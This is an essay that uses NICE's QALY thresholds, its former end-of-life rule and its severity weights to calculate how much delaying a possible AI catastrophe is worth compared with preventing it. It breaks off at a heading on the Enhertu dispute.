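# Valuing a delay of AI catastrophe by the rules used for life-prolonging and curative treatments

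## What a QALY counts, and what it means to delay a catastrophe

Much of health economics consists of comparing treatments that do very different things. A life-prolonging treatment postpones death from a disease without removing the disease, while a curative treatment restores the patient to normal or near-normal life expectancy and health. No health service can afford every treatment, so health services have to decide how much a few extra months of life are worth compared with a cure, and some have written rules for this.

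A similar comparison arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think that future AI systems could cause human extinction. Slowing AI development might prevent that or only delay it. Even a delay would be worth something to people alive today, because they would get some extra years. The medical rules offer a way to calculate how much it is worth, at least if the analogy between a threatened patient and a threatened population holds.

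### Counting health in QALYs

Analysts usually measure health gains in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts the same. Analysts give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply it by the time the patient spends in that state.

Suppose a cancer patient on current care would live for one year at a weight of 0.6, which makes 0.6 QALYs. With a new drug, she would live for a year and a half at a weight of 0.7, which makes 1.05 QALYs. The drug's benefit is the difference, 0.45 QALYs, which combines the gain from living longer with the gain from feeling better.

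The weights come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and a "value set" converts the answers into one number. Researchers build the value set by asking members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be. (Some states come out below zero, which means that people judged them worse than being dead.)

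The choice of weights shifts the balance between longer life and better life. England adopted a new value set in August 2026 (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade body). Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, had already re-run 39 past funding decisions with the new weights. The QALY gains of cancer drugs, which mostly lengthen life, rose by 12.5% on average, while the gains of non-cancer drugs that improve life without lengthening it fell by 37.5%. This happened because the new weights are higher and closer together. An extra year of life counts at the full weight of the patient's health state, so it adds more QALYs when the weights are higher. An improvement in health counts as the difference between two weights, which is now smaller.

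### What the NHS will pay, and what other patients lose

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund. The NHS must normally fund a treatment within three months of NICE recommending it, under regulations set out in NICE's methods manual (NICE, 2022, last updated in March 2026).

NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it provides. If the imaginary cancer drug costs £13,500 more than current care, it costs £30,000 per extra QALY. NICE then compares that figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most the NHS will normally pay for one extra QALY. The threshold is a range. NICE will usually approve a treatment that falls below the range if the evidence is sound. Above it, NICE's committees want a stronger case as the cost per QALY rises.

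For most of NICE's existence, its standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in April 2026 (NICE, 2025). The £30,000 drug has therefore moved from the top of the range to the middle. NICE says this was the first time a government had changed the standard threshold since the institute was created 26 years earlier. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of around 70.

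Money spent on those extra medicines can't pay for anything else, and the health that other patients lose as a result is the medicines' opportunity cost, which doesn't appear in the announcement. NICE accepts this principle. Its manual links the highest acceptable cost per QALY to the opportunity cost of the programmes that a new treatment displaces, though NICE acknowledges there that it lacks the information to calculate an exact figure.

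*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports existing estimates that producing one more QALY in the NHS costs about £13,000, well below even the old range. At that cost, spending £13,500 on the cancer drug to gain 0.45 QALYs would deprive other patients of about 1.04 QALYs.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object to the new range for this reason. They attribute the rise to pressure from the US government and drug companies, and find no evidence that the NHS's opportunity cost has gone up. The government argues that higher prices will bring investment and faster access to new medicines, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection about health. NICE's figure of three to five medicines and the drug industry's early estimate, reported in Marshall (2026), *15,000 patients per year could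 benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, both count the gains without subtracting what other patients lose.

The level of the threshold matters less for the AI question than this dispute might suggest. A threshold converts QALYs into pounds at the same rate whether they come from a short extension of life or from a cure, so it cancels out of the ratio of their values. The threshold would matter a great deal to someone asking how much money to spend on a delay, or what else that money could do.

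Discounting doesn't cancel out. Health economists give less weight to later benefits than to earlier ones, partly because people tend to prefer benefits sooner and partly because money that a health service keeps today can do more good later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% for both costs and health, so a QALY *t* years from now counts as 1/1.035<sup>*t*</sup> of a QALY today, which is 0.71 after ten years and 0.25 after forty.

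### Every life saved is a death postponed

An antibiotic that cures a 30-year-old of sepsis delays her death from this week to, with luck, her eighties. A cancer drug that adds six months delays death by less. In plain QALY arithmetic, then, a cure and an extension are the same kind of thing, and they differ in how many years the patient gains and how good those years are.

Suppose that another drug cured the imaginary cancer patient and gave her 20 years at a weight of 0.8. That makes 16 QALYs, or 15.4 more than current care. The life-prolonging drug adds 0.45, about 3% as much. Discounting at 3.5% a year, with the first year counted in full, reduces the cure's gain to about 11.2 QALYs, because most of its years lie far off. The life-prolonging drug's gain hardly shrinks, so it is now worth about 4% of the cure's. Neither percentage gives extra weight to cures or to dying patients.

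### A one-year delay, worked through

The same calculation applies to a catastrophe. Pure delay means postponing a possible catastrophe without changing its probability. A delay would be pure if AI developers stopped for a year, nobody learned anything, and the developers then built the same systems with the same flaws. A risk-reducing delay also lowers the probability, for example because safety research advances during the year. Prevention removes the catastrophe.

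People who want to slow AI down usually hope the delay will reduce the risk. But it makes sense to value pure delay separately, because it is the closest match to a drug that adds a year of life and leaves the disease in place.

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that they have 40 years left on average, and that there is a 10% chance that AI kills all of them very soon. The population is the United Nations figure for 2024, as given in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) projects 8.30 billion for July 2026, but the difference won't matter here. The 40 years and the 10% are round numbers for illustration, and the 10% is not a forecast.

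If nobody does anything, there is a 90% chance that everyone gets their 40 years, which gives 0.9 × 8.2 billion × 40, or about 295.2 billion expected life-years. Prevention makes the 40 years certain and brings the total to 328 billion. With a one-year pure delay, everyone gets one year for sure and then faces the same 10% risk to the remaining 39.

| | Expected life-years (billions) | Gain over doing nothing (billions) | Share of the gain from prevention |
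| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | 295.2 | – | – |
| One-year pure delay | 296.0 | 0.82 | 1/40 |
| One-year delay that cuts the risk to 9% | 299.2 | 4.0 | about 1/8 |
| Prevention | 328.0 | 32.8 | 1 |

Pure delay gains 0.82 billion life-years, and preventing the catastrophe altogether gains about 33 billion. A delay's relative credit is the ratio of its value to the value of preventing the same catastrophe. Here that ratio is 1/40.

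In this example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 3.28 billion life-years. The pure delay is worth a quarter of that, so it's worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.75%.

The 1/40 ratio doesn't depend on the 10% risk. If *N* people have *L* years left each, the probability of catastrophe is *p* and the delay is *d* years, pure delay gains *N* × *p* × *d* life-years and prevention gains *N* × *p* × *L*. The relative credit is *d*/*L*, because *N* and *p* cancel. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 60% will disagree about how much a delay is worth, but they should agree that it's worth 1/40 as much as prevention.

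The value of a delay varies widely around this average. For someone with five years left, a one-year delay is worth a fifth as much as prevention, and for a child with 75 years left it's worth 1/75 as much. Because of this variation, the formula overstates the value of long delays. It gives a ten-year delay a credit of 1/4, but some people would have died within the ten years anyway and can't benefit from the full delay, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

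Even a small change in the risk outweighs all this. If the risk falls from *p* to *q* during the delay, each person gains (*p* − *q*) × *L* + *q* × *d* years. The first term is the gain from prevention, and the second is what remains of the gain from pure delay. When a one-year delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, more than four fifths of the gain comes from the first term. If the risk instead rose from 10% to just under 10.3% during the year, the whole benefit of the delay would be gone. So when someone puts a high value on slowing AI down, it's worth checking how much of that value comes from the added time and how much from an assumption about safety.

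The example assumes that nobody dies of anything else during the extra year, which very slightly overstates the value of the delay. It gives every year of life the same quality, so life-years equal QALYs. Health declines with age, so NICE has analysts use lower quality weights for older patients. Doing the same here would reduce the value of the distant years that only prevention secures, and so raise the credit for delay a little above 1/40. If people spent the extra year dreading the catastrophe, the credit would fall again. The example also leaves out discounting, which gives the near year more weight than the distant ones, as it did for the cancer patient.

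It also assumes that AI brings no benefit if all goes well, which is probably the most misleading of the simplifications. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a delay postpones the cures too, and some people will die waiting for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) builds an argument on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the development of AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If such benefits are counted, a pure delay could have negative value.

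Finally, the example takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations count too, prevention protects far more than 33 billion life-years, and the credit for a short pure delay shrinks to almost nothing. Counting lives instead of life-years reduces that credit even further, because a pure delay doesn't change the expected number of deaths in the catastrophe.

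Within these limits, plain counting gives 1/40. But NICE doesn't always rely on plain counting alone. Its manual lets committees recommend some treatments that lower the population's total health, because there is an ethical case for valuing certain patients' gains more highly. From 2009 to 2022, NICE also gave extra weight to life extension for patients expected to die soon. A population with a 10% chance of dying very soon is at least a little like those patients. Do such medical rules give a reason to move the credit for delay away from 1/40?

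## NICE's end-of-life rule, 2009 to 2022

The medical rule that came closest to giving short delays extra weight grew out of a dispute over kidney cancer drugs. In August 2008, NICE issued draft guidance rejecting all four new drugs it was assessing for advanced kidney cancer: sunitinib, bevacizumab, sorafenib and temsirolimus. Kirby (2008), in *'Devastating blow' to kidney cancer sufferers*, reported outrage from charities. The decision left patients with one option, interferon, and John Wagstaff of the South Wales Cancer Institute said about 75% of them got no real benefit from it.

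The health economist James Raftery (2009) reports in *End of life drugs* that Pfizer, which makes sunitinib, estimated the drug's cost at £72,000 per QALY, while NICE's independent experts estimated it at £105,000. Both figures were far above the top of NICE's range, then £30,000.

Mike Richards, the government's cancer director, was meanwhile reviewing what should happen to NHS patients who paid for rejected drugs themselves. He recommended that the Department of Health and NICE find a way to make available some drugs that would not count as cost-effective. In *Assessing technologies at the end of life*, a review that NICE funded, Dixon, Longworth and Wailoo (2009) point out that this recommendation had no scientific evidence behind it. Richards relied on "a common perception" that cost-effectiveness analysis undervalued support for dying patients, and the review describes his choice of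 people to consult as highly selective.

NICE then held a five-week consultation on a rule. In NICE's press release, its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said that patients and the public place considerable value on treatments that might extend life when death is close. However, *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* (McHugh, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 10 of the 29 members of NICE's Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, had earlier thought it acceptable to exceed the threshold to extend life.

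The rule took effect on 5 January 2009, and NICE approved sunitinib the following month. Cancer Research UK's *NICE recommends Sutent (sunitinib) for advanced kidney cancer* (2009) attributes the approval partly to Pfizer's agreement to supply the first round of treatment free. But Raftery notes that NICE had already allowed for price changes when it turned the drug down. Newer trial results had lowered the estimated cost to about £50,000 per QALY, but NICE would still have rejected the drug under its ordinary threshold, so the approval depended on the new rule.

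### Which treatments qualified

The rule came into play only when a treatment's most plausible cost was above £30,000 per QALY. Under the revised text, NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009), the treatment then had to meet three criteria:

- It was for patients with a short life expectancy, normally less than 24 months.
- There was sufficient evidence that it extended life, normally by at least an additional 3 months, compared with current NHS treatment.
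- Its licence or other indication covered a small patient population.

For the small-population criterion, NICE first proposed a limit of 7,000 new patients a year, but the revised text has no number. NICE dropped this criterion in 2016. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) records that NICE also relaxed the evidence requirement that year, so that a drug needed only "the prospect of" a 3-month gain.

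Once a treatment qualified, the committee considered giving its QALYs greater weight, assuming that patients would live the added months at the full quality of life of a healthy person of the same age. The committee also calculated how much additional weight the treatment would need to fall within the normal threshold range, then considered whether it could accept that weight. This order is odd, because one would normally decide how much a benefit is worth before checking whether the treatment passes.

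### Where £50,000 and 1.7 came from

NICE's 2009 text set no maximum weight. After the sunitinib decision, Raftery guessed that the weight was around two, since doubling the QALYs would cut the drug's cost per QALY from £50,000 to £25,000. The drug only had to reach £30,000, which requires a weight of 1.67.

Later decisions settled at about the same level. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) cites a count of 25 appraisals that used the rule. NICE recommended the treatment in 18 of them, at an average of around £49,000 per QALY. *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* (McHugh, van Exel and colleagues, 2018) cites another review of decisions, which found an implied weight of 1.7, and reports that a £50,000 threshold had "emerged over time". The figure of 1.7 therefore reflects what committees had been willing to approve,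 not a measurement of how much more the last months of life are worth.

Officially, NICE never changed the threshold, and the committee adjusted the benefits instead. Dixon and colleagues explain that this was because the threshold represents opportunity cost, and other patients lose just as much when the beneficiary is dying. For the drug under review, multiplying its QALYs by 1.7 has the same effect as raising the £30,000 limit to £51,000.

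A later NICE review of 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019 found that 65 of them (18%) had received the end-of-life weighting. Charlton reported in 2019 that every treatment that had benefited up to then was a cancer drug.

### A drug that adds four months

Suppose a drug costs £11,000 more than current care and gives a dying patient four more months at a quality weight of 0.7. The gain is 4/12 × 0.7, or 0.233 QALYs, at about £47,000 per QALY. NICE would reject the drug at the ordinary threshold. Multiplying the gain by 1.7 gives 0.397 weighted QALYs at about £28,000 each, so the drug passes. The most the NHS would pay for those four months rises from £7,000 to £11,900.

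Now compare the drug with a cure that adds 20 years at a weight of 0.8, or 16 QALYs without discounting. That is about 69 times the drug's unweighted gain. If only the drug gets the weight, the cure is still worth about 40 times as much. In other words, the end-of-life weight raises the relative credit of a four-month extension from 1/69 to 1/40. (It is a coincidence that 1/40 was also the credit for a one-year delay of an AI catastrophe.)

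That comparison favours the extension most, because it gives the cure no extra weight. It would apply if the cure were for somebody else, such as a patient with a serious disease who was not about to die of it.

### Whether a cure earned the same weight

A cure for the same dying patients could meet NICE's criteria, which set a minimum gain of 3 months and no maximum. NICE assessed life expectancy under existing care, so a treatment that gave those patients 20 more years met the criteria as easily as one that gave them 4 months.

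NICE's committees applied the rule to potential cures, even though the summary at the top of the text describes it as being for people with "incurable illnesses", which a strict reader could take to exclude them. One example is axicabtagene ciloleucel, a lymphoma treatment made by collecting a patient's own immune cells and modifying them. In the company's main trial, the survival curve levelled off after about two years with roughly 45% of patients still alive, and the company modelled patients who responded as having the same death rate as the general population. NICE's committee acknowledged that the treatment could cure patients, concluded that it met both remaining end-of-life criteria, and recommended it at a cost below £50,000 per QALY.

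When the same patients could receive either an extension or a cure, the weight applied to both and did not change their relative value. In the example, the drug provides 0.397 weighted QALYs and the cure 27.2, so the drug's relative credit returns to 1/69. Delaying an AI catastrophe and preventing it outright would also benefit the same people, so even if a threatened population qualified as dying patients, a weight of this form would raise the value of both options and leave their ratio unchanged.

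The assumption about quality of life slightly raises the value of the drug's four months relative to the cure's 20 years. If both groups of added months count at the same healthy level, the ratio is 1/60, whatever that level is. Without the assumption, the ratio is lower because the drug's months are of lower quality than the cure's (0.7 against 0.8).

This adjustment could not have justified the whole weight. Even if the drug's four added months counted at 1, the highest possible value, they would cost £33,000 per QALY, and the committee would still need another reason to approve the drug. Each added month counts at its full value, so raising that value from 0.78 to 1 increases it by only 28%. Raftery thought the adjustment might cut sunitinib's cost per QALY by a factor of almost four because he compared improvements in quality, from 0.70 to 0.78 with the drug and from 0.70 to 1 at best.

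### The equal-value life-year

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, makes a similar adjustment for all patients. It reports results in both QALYs and equal-value life-years. Equal-value life-years count each added year of life at about 0.85, roughly the average quality of life in the healthy US population, however ill or disabled the patient is. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs.

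The institute adopted equal-value life-years in response to the complaint that using QALYs discriminates against disabled and chronically ill people. If a patient's quality weight is 0.5, a drug that gives her ten more years produces half as many QALYs as it would for someone in full health. With equal-value life-years, both patients' added years count the same.

In the example, the drug's four months come to 0.28 equal-value life-years and the cure's 20 years to about 17. The ratio is again 1/60, because four months is a sixtieth of 20 years. The measure therefore helps life-prolonging treatments for people in poor health, but it gives no bonus for being close to death and never counts an added month for more than a month in full health. NICE's rule gave such a bonus and could value an added month above a healthy one. With a weight of 1.7, a month at a quality of life of 0.7 counted as 1.19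 months in full health.

### Rescue, and the patients who pay for it

One reason to value a dying patient's month more highly than a healthy person's is the rule of rescue, the idea that we must help someone whose life is in immediate danger even when the same money would do more good elsewhere. Sinclair's example is the Chilean miners trapped underground in 2010. If a minister had refused to rescue them because the cost per life-year was 20% above the normal threshold for healthcare, there would have been an outcry, and few people would have thought the outcry unreasonable.

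Health services seem to follow the same instinct. Sinclair cites an estimate that a given budget could produce 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis or 1,197 through campaigns to stop people smoking, yet everyone in Britain who needs dialysis gets it. In the early 1990s, officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and placed surgery for appendicitis just below dental caps. The plan failed because, according to the physician David Hadorn, people can't stand by while an identified person's life is visibly under threat.

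It's hard to see why being identified should matter morally. Sinclair imagines a funding panel that meets a patient and approves his drug, then a week later refuses the same drug to a clinically identical patient because nobody on the panel has met him. The second patient would rightly feel cheated. Patients who lose out when the NHS pays for an end-of-life drug are in much the same position, since they are also ill but nobody knows who they are.

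*NICE's new methods* (Charlton and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the drugs approved under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gave cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year and deprived other patients of 18,330 to 27,496. The drugs cost about £549 million a year, according to McHugh and colleagues. The lower loss assumes that the NHS could otherwise have bought a QALY for £30,000, and the higher loss assumes £20,000. The estimated net loss is therefore about 5,900 to 15,100 QALYs a year.

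Applying the end-of-life weight of 1.7 raises the 12,401 QALYs gained to about 21,100, which is more than the lower estimate of the losses but well below the higher one. At the more recent estimate of £13,000 per QALY, the losses would be around 42,000 QALYs, about twice the weighted gain, and the policy would fail badly even with its own weight applied.

A believer in the rule of rescue can accept some net loss, since a duty to rescue is by definition a duty to spend money that could do more good elsewhere. They would find it harder to answer the objection that NICE gave extra weight to the QALYs gained from a new drug but not to those lost when money was moved to fund it. *NICE's new methods* gives the example of money diverted from palliative care. The patients who lose that care may be just as close to death as those who get the new drug, yet NICE weighted their QALYs at 1 and the drug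 recipients' at 1.7.

### Time to prepare for death

Sinclair thinks the need for time to prepare for death better explains the urge to rescue. People want to settle their affairs, say goodbye and come to terms with how their lives have gone. He asks us to choose between two groups of 40-year-olds who will all die in a month without treatment. One group has known this since the age of 20, and the other has just found out. He would rather give the second group nine more weeks than give the first group ten.

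This is a plausible reason to value a short extension highly, and plain QALY arithmetic omits it. But it fits NICE's criteria badly, as Sinclair himself shows. NICE measured life expectancy from the treatment decision, so it treated a patient who had known for years that she was dying the same as one who had just found out. Its two-year limit was also longer than most people need to put their affairs in order. And the 3-month minimum would normally exclude a drug that gave someone with a week to live a second week, though that week might be the most valuable one for this purpose.

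The same reasoning counts against giving the extra weight to every added year. Charlton complains that the rule treated a three-month extension the same as a five-year one, and if the purpose is to allow time for goodbyes, only the first few months should get the extra weight.

Sinclair proposes a weight that starts high and shrinks over the months gained. Unlike NICE's weight, this would change the comparison between an extension and a cure for the same patients. If, for illustration, a weight of 1.7 covered only the first four months of any gain, the drug would still be worth 0.397 weighted QALYs, but the cure would rise only from 16 to about 16.2, because nearly all of its years come later. The extension would then be worth about 1/41 as much as the cure, compared with 1/69 under NICE's rule. A medical weight therefore raises the value of delay relative to cure if it applies to the first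 months gained, but not if it applies to the patient, as NICE's did.

### When little time is left

Another defence is that each month is worth more to people who have few left. It assumes diminishing marginal utility, which here means that each further year of life adds less value than the one before. If dying patients do value their time more highly than QALYs allow, giving it extra weight corrects a measurement error rather than favouring them.

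Dixon and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 17 papers. Many of the studies asked people to choose between a period in poor health and a shorter period in full health. Someone who would accept seven healthy years in place of ten unhealthy ones gives the poorer state a weight of 0.7. If people value time more near death, they should be less willing to give it up when the periods are short, and the weights should be higher.

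They were higher on the whole, but mostly by less than 0.03. Several studies found the reverse, and most had fewer than 100 participants. In a separate study, terminally ill patients rated their own health 0.08 higher after six months than at the start. But this comparison included only patients who survived the six months, and some of them may have been getting better.

An effect of 0.03 is far too small. It would raise the quality of the drug's four months from 0.7 to 0.73, equivalent to a weight of 1.04. This kind of question measures how people trade time against health, so it could miss a general increase in the value of all remaining time. The studies therefore don't rule out a larger premium, but neither they nor NICE provided evidence for one. Charlton reviewed 32 NICE policy documents, interviewed eight people involved in or close to NICE's work, and concluded that NICE never gave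 an empirical or theoretical basis for any of the three criteria.

### Why NICE dropped the rule

NICE eventually adopted a similar view. In its *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes*, published for consultation in August 2021, it proposed abolishing the rule on the grounds that there was no evidence that society values treatments at the end of life over other treatments. Later in the document, NICE refers instead to "limited evidence", which is more accurate because surveys of the public had produced mixed results.

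In January 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rule with weights based on severity, and kept 1.7 as the highest weight. It saw better evidence that people want to give priority to very severe diseases, and it thought it fairer to extend the extra weight beyond the cancer drugs that had mainly benefited from the rule. The old rule had excluded patients whose severe disease would not kill them within two years, however much health they stood to lose.

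## The severity weights NICE has used since 2022

The severity weights favour patients who stand to lose a lot of health, whether by dying early or by living for years with a poor quality of life. NICE measures the loss in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs a patient loses to the disease under current care. Proportional shortfall is the same loss as a share of the QALYs the patient would have had without the disease.

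Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide to the calculation that NICE funded, gives these formulas:

- absolute shortfall = *Q*<sub>h</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>
- proportional shortfall = (*Q*<sub>h</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>) / *Q*<sub>h</sub>

*Q*<sub>h</sub> is the number of QALYs that people in the general population of the same age and sex as the patients can expect over the rest of their lives. *Q*<sub>c</sub> is the number that the patients can expect with the care the NHS already provides. Analysts discount both at 3.5% a year, even in the unusual appraisals where a committee accepts a lower rate for the treatment's benefits.

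NICE sets the cut-offs in its manual:

| Severity weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | under 85% | under 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

If the two shortfalls give different weights, the higher one applies. A patient group exactly on a cut-off also gets the higher weight. The committee multiplies the QALYs that the new treatment adds by this weight, then works out the cost per QALY.

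The cut-offs are high enough that patients can lose about half of their remaining health and get no extra weight. In Wailoo's worked example, the patients are 62 on average and a third are women. People of the same age and sex in the general population can expect 11.96 discounted QALYs, and the patients can expect 6.03. They lose 5.93 QALYs, and their weight is 1.

Only future health counts towards the shortfall, so a patient who has been ill since childhood has the same shortfall as one who fell ill last month if they are the same age and sex and have the same prospects.

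### The same prognosis at 25 and at 80

Suppose a 25-year-old woman and an 80-year-old man both have a cancer that will kill them in a year, and that both will spend the year at a quality weight of 0.6. Without the cancer, she would have lived another 55 years at an average weight of 0.88, and he would have lived another nine at 0.75. These are round numbers for illustration. Discounting at 3.5%, with the first year counted in full, gives:

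| | 25-year-old | 80-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QALYs without the disease | 22.1 | 5.9 |
| QALYs under current care | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Absolute shortfall | 21.5 | 5.3 |
| Proportional shortfall | 97% | 90% |
| Severity weight | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Both patients are about to lose nearly all the QALYs they would otherwise have had, but the woman has almost four times as many to lose. Her absolute shortfall is well past 18. The man's could never reach 12, because he would have only 5.9 QALYs without the disease. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, estimate that an absolute shortfall of 12 becomes impossible at about age 62. Older patients therefore have to qualify through proportional shortfall, which the man's remaining year reduces. His 0.6 QALYs are 10% of what he would have had without the disease, while hers are only 3%.

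He would get the higher weight only if he had less than 0.3 QALYs left, which is about six months at the same quality. She would get it even if she had seven years left. The end-of-life rule treated both patients the same, since both would die within 24 months.

Without discounting, she would lose 47.8 QALYs and he would lose about 6.2, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Discounting reduces the ratio to four to one.

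Patients can qualify for extra weight decades before they are expected to die. Wailoo illustrates the formulas with a 20-year-old whose disease halves her quality of life and kills her at 70 instead of 80. With discounting, she can expect 12.1 QALYs instead of 25.8, a loss of 13.7 QALYs, or 53%. Her treatment therefore gets a weight of 1.2, the same as for the 80-year-old with a year to live. Under the old rule, she would not have qualified for another 48 years.

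She qualifies only on absolute shortfall and he qualifies only on proportional shortfall, so either measure alone would have excluded one of them.

### One multiplier for extensions and cures

Neither formula depends on the new treatment. *Q*<sub>h</sub> describes people without the disease and *Q*<sub>c</sub> patients on existing care, so a committee could set the weight before learning what the new treatment does. Unlike the end-of-life rule, the severity weights require no minimum gain, so a drug that adds a week of life gets the same multiplier as a cure for the same disease.

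Suppose that an extension would bring the patients' total to *Q*<sub>e</sub> QALYs and a cure would bring it to *Q*<sub>k</sub>. If the severity weight is *w*, the value of the extension relative to the cure is:

*w*(*Q*<sub>e</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>) / *w*(*Q*<sub>k</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>) = (*Q*<sub>e</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>) / (*Q*<sub>k</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>)

The weight cancels, as the end-of-life weight did.

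The life-prolonging drug in the first example gave a patient a year and a half at a quality of life of 0.7 instead of a year at 0.6, which adds 0.44 QALYs after discounting. A complete cure would give the 25-year-old the 21.5 QALYs she would otherwise lose, so the drug is worth 1/49 as much as the cure. Her severity weight of 1.7 doesn't change this ratio, because it applies to both treatments. For the 80-year-old, the drug is worth 1/12 as much as the cure.

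A complete cure restores exactly the absolute shortfall, so the credit an extension gets relative to a cure is its gain divided by that shortfall. For a fixed extension, this ratio falls as the shortfall grows. A few extra months are therefore closest to negligible, compared with a cure, for the patients whose absolute shortfall earns them the largest weight.

The weights do affect comparisons between different patients. If the NHS had to choose between extending the 80-year-old's life and curing the 25-year-old, the extension would get a weight of 1.2 and the cure 1.7, which would cut the relative value of the extension by almost 30%. If the cure were for somebody with a mild disease, and so had a weight of 1, the relative value of the extension would rise by 20%.

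A treatment's severity weight can also depend on the order in which treatments arrive. Under NICE's manual, a treatment that is approved with a severity weight and becomes established practice counts as current care when the next one is assessed. Once the 80-year-old has the life-prolonging drug, his proportional shortfall drops from 90% to 82%, so a cure that arrives afterwards gets a weight of 1 instead of the 1.2 it would have got if it had arrived first. This happens because treatments are judged one at a time, and it's hard to see why a cure should count for less because a weaker drug came before it.

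### How NICE chose the numbers

NICE needs the agreement of the Department of Health and Social Care to adopt methods that cost the NHS more. It therefore spread the extra weight it had been giving to end-of-life drugs over a wider range of severe diseases. Analysts reviewed the 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019 and chose cut-offs and weights that kept the average weight per decision about the same.

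Wailoo and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic simplification, because it treats every decision as equally expensive, whether the drug is for a hundred patients or ten thousand. NICE accepts in its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) that it lacked robust evidence on how much society values treating severe conditions, so the numbers, like the old 1.7, reflect past spending.

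### What happened to the end-of-life drugs

Three analyses have compared the old rule with the new one. Wailoo and colleagues, who had access to confidential data, examined 555 decisions, of which 464 came before the change and 91 after it. Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson (2024), in *Understanding the NICE severity premium*, used published documents for 138 decisions from 2020 to 2022. NICE's own staff judged which of the 91 later decisions would have met the old criteria. The table gives the severity weight for decisions that met the end-of-life criteria, or would have done:

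| Period and source of the count | End-of-life decisions | Weight 1 | Weight 1.2 | Weight 1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2021, Wailoo and colleagues | 81 | 7 | 58 | 16 |
| 2020–2022, Njoroge and colleagues | 46 | 9 | 32 | 5 |
| 2022–2024, NICE | 22 | 1 | 14 | 7 |

In the largest sample, 91% of end-of-life decisions would still have received some extra weight, but only 20% would have received a weight of 1.7. Njoroge and colleagues give the first figure as 91% in their abstract but 80% in their detailed results.

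Wailoo's 62-year-olds show why so many drop to a weight of 1.2. They would have 11.96 QALYs without the disease, so they lose 95% only if they have 0.6 or less left, about one year of life at a quality weight of 0.6. The end-of-life rule covered patients with up to two years to live.

The higher weight, 1.7, is even rarer across all decisions, whether or not they concern end-of-life drugs. It would have applied to 38 of the 464 earlier decisions (8.2%) and did apply to 10 of the 91 later ones (11.0%). In all the earlier decisions with an absolute shortfall above 18, the patients' average starting age was below 20, so in practice almost all other patients who get the 1.7 weight get it through proportional shortfall.

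NICE's committees often accept less severity weighting than companies claim. Rupniewska, Qureshi and colleagues studied 41 appraisals in which the company claimed a severity weight, and presented the results in November 2026 as *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*. Committees accepted some weight in 39 of the 41. Of the 18 companies that claimed 1.7, ten got it in full, six got 1.2, and two got 1.7 only in narrower circumstances.

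### Whether the change was neutral

Wailoo and colleagues found that decisions made before 2022 would have had a mean weight of 1.116 under the new weights, compared with 1.125 for decisions made afterwards. They concluded that the change had been roughly cost-neutral. The actual mean under the earlier end-of-life rule was 1.122, which is also close to 1.125.

NICE estimated that if it had kept the old rule, the 91 later decisions would have had a mean weight of 1.169. More of the drugs it considered after 2022 were for dying patients, and the old rule would have given those drugs a large extra weight. The new weights gave the same 91 decisions about a quarter less extra weight than the old rule would have. NICE thinks 1.169 is more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, the new weights were neutral compared with past decisions but probably not compared with what would have happened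 under the old rule.

The average weight also depends on whether appraisals or decisions are counted, since one appraisal can contain several decisions, for instance about different groups of patients. When each appraisal is counted once, NICE's average fell from 1.157 under the old rule to 1.102 under the new one. The drug industry's trade body counts appraisals and has reached gloomier conclusions than NICE, which counts decisions because it did so when designing the weights. NICE also estimates that it would need more than 400 decisions under the new rule to detect a difference of 0.05, so 91 decisions are too few.

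NICE puts more emphasis on approval rates. It recommended the treatment in 84.4% of decisions with a severity weight and 82.7% of those with an end-of-life weight. These rates offer patients some reassurance, but they are little help in judging whether the new weights are less generous. Njoroge and colleagues point out that companies typically price their drugs to fit the threshold, so a lower weight may lead to lower prices instead of more rejections.

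### The dispute over Enhertu

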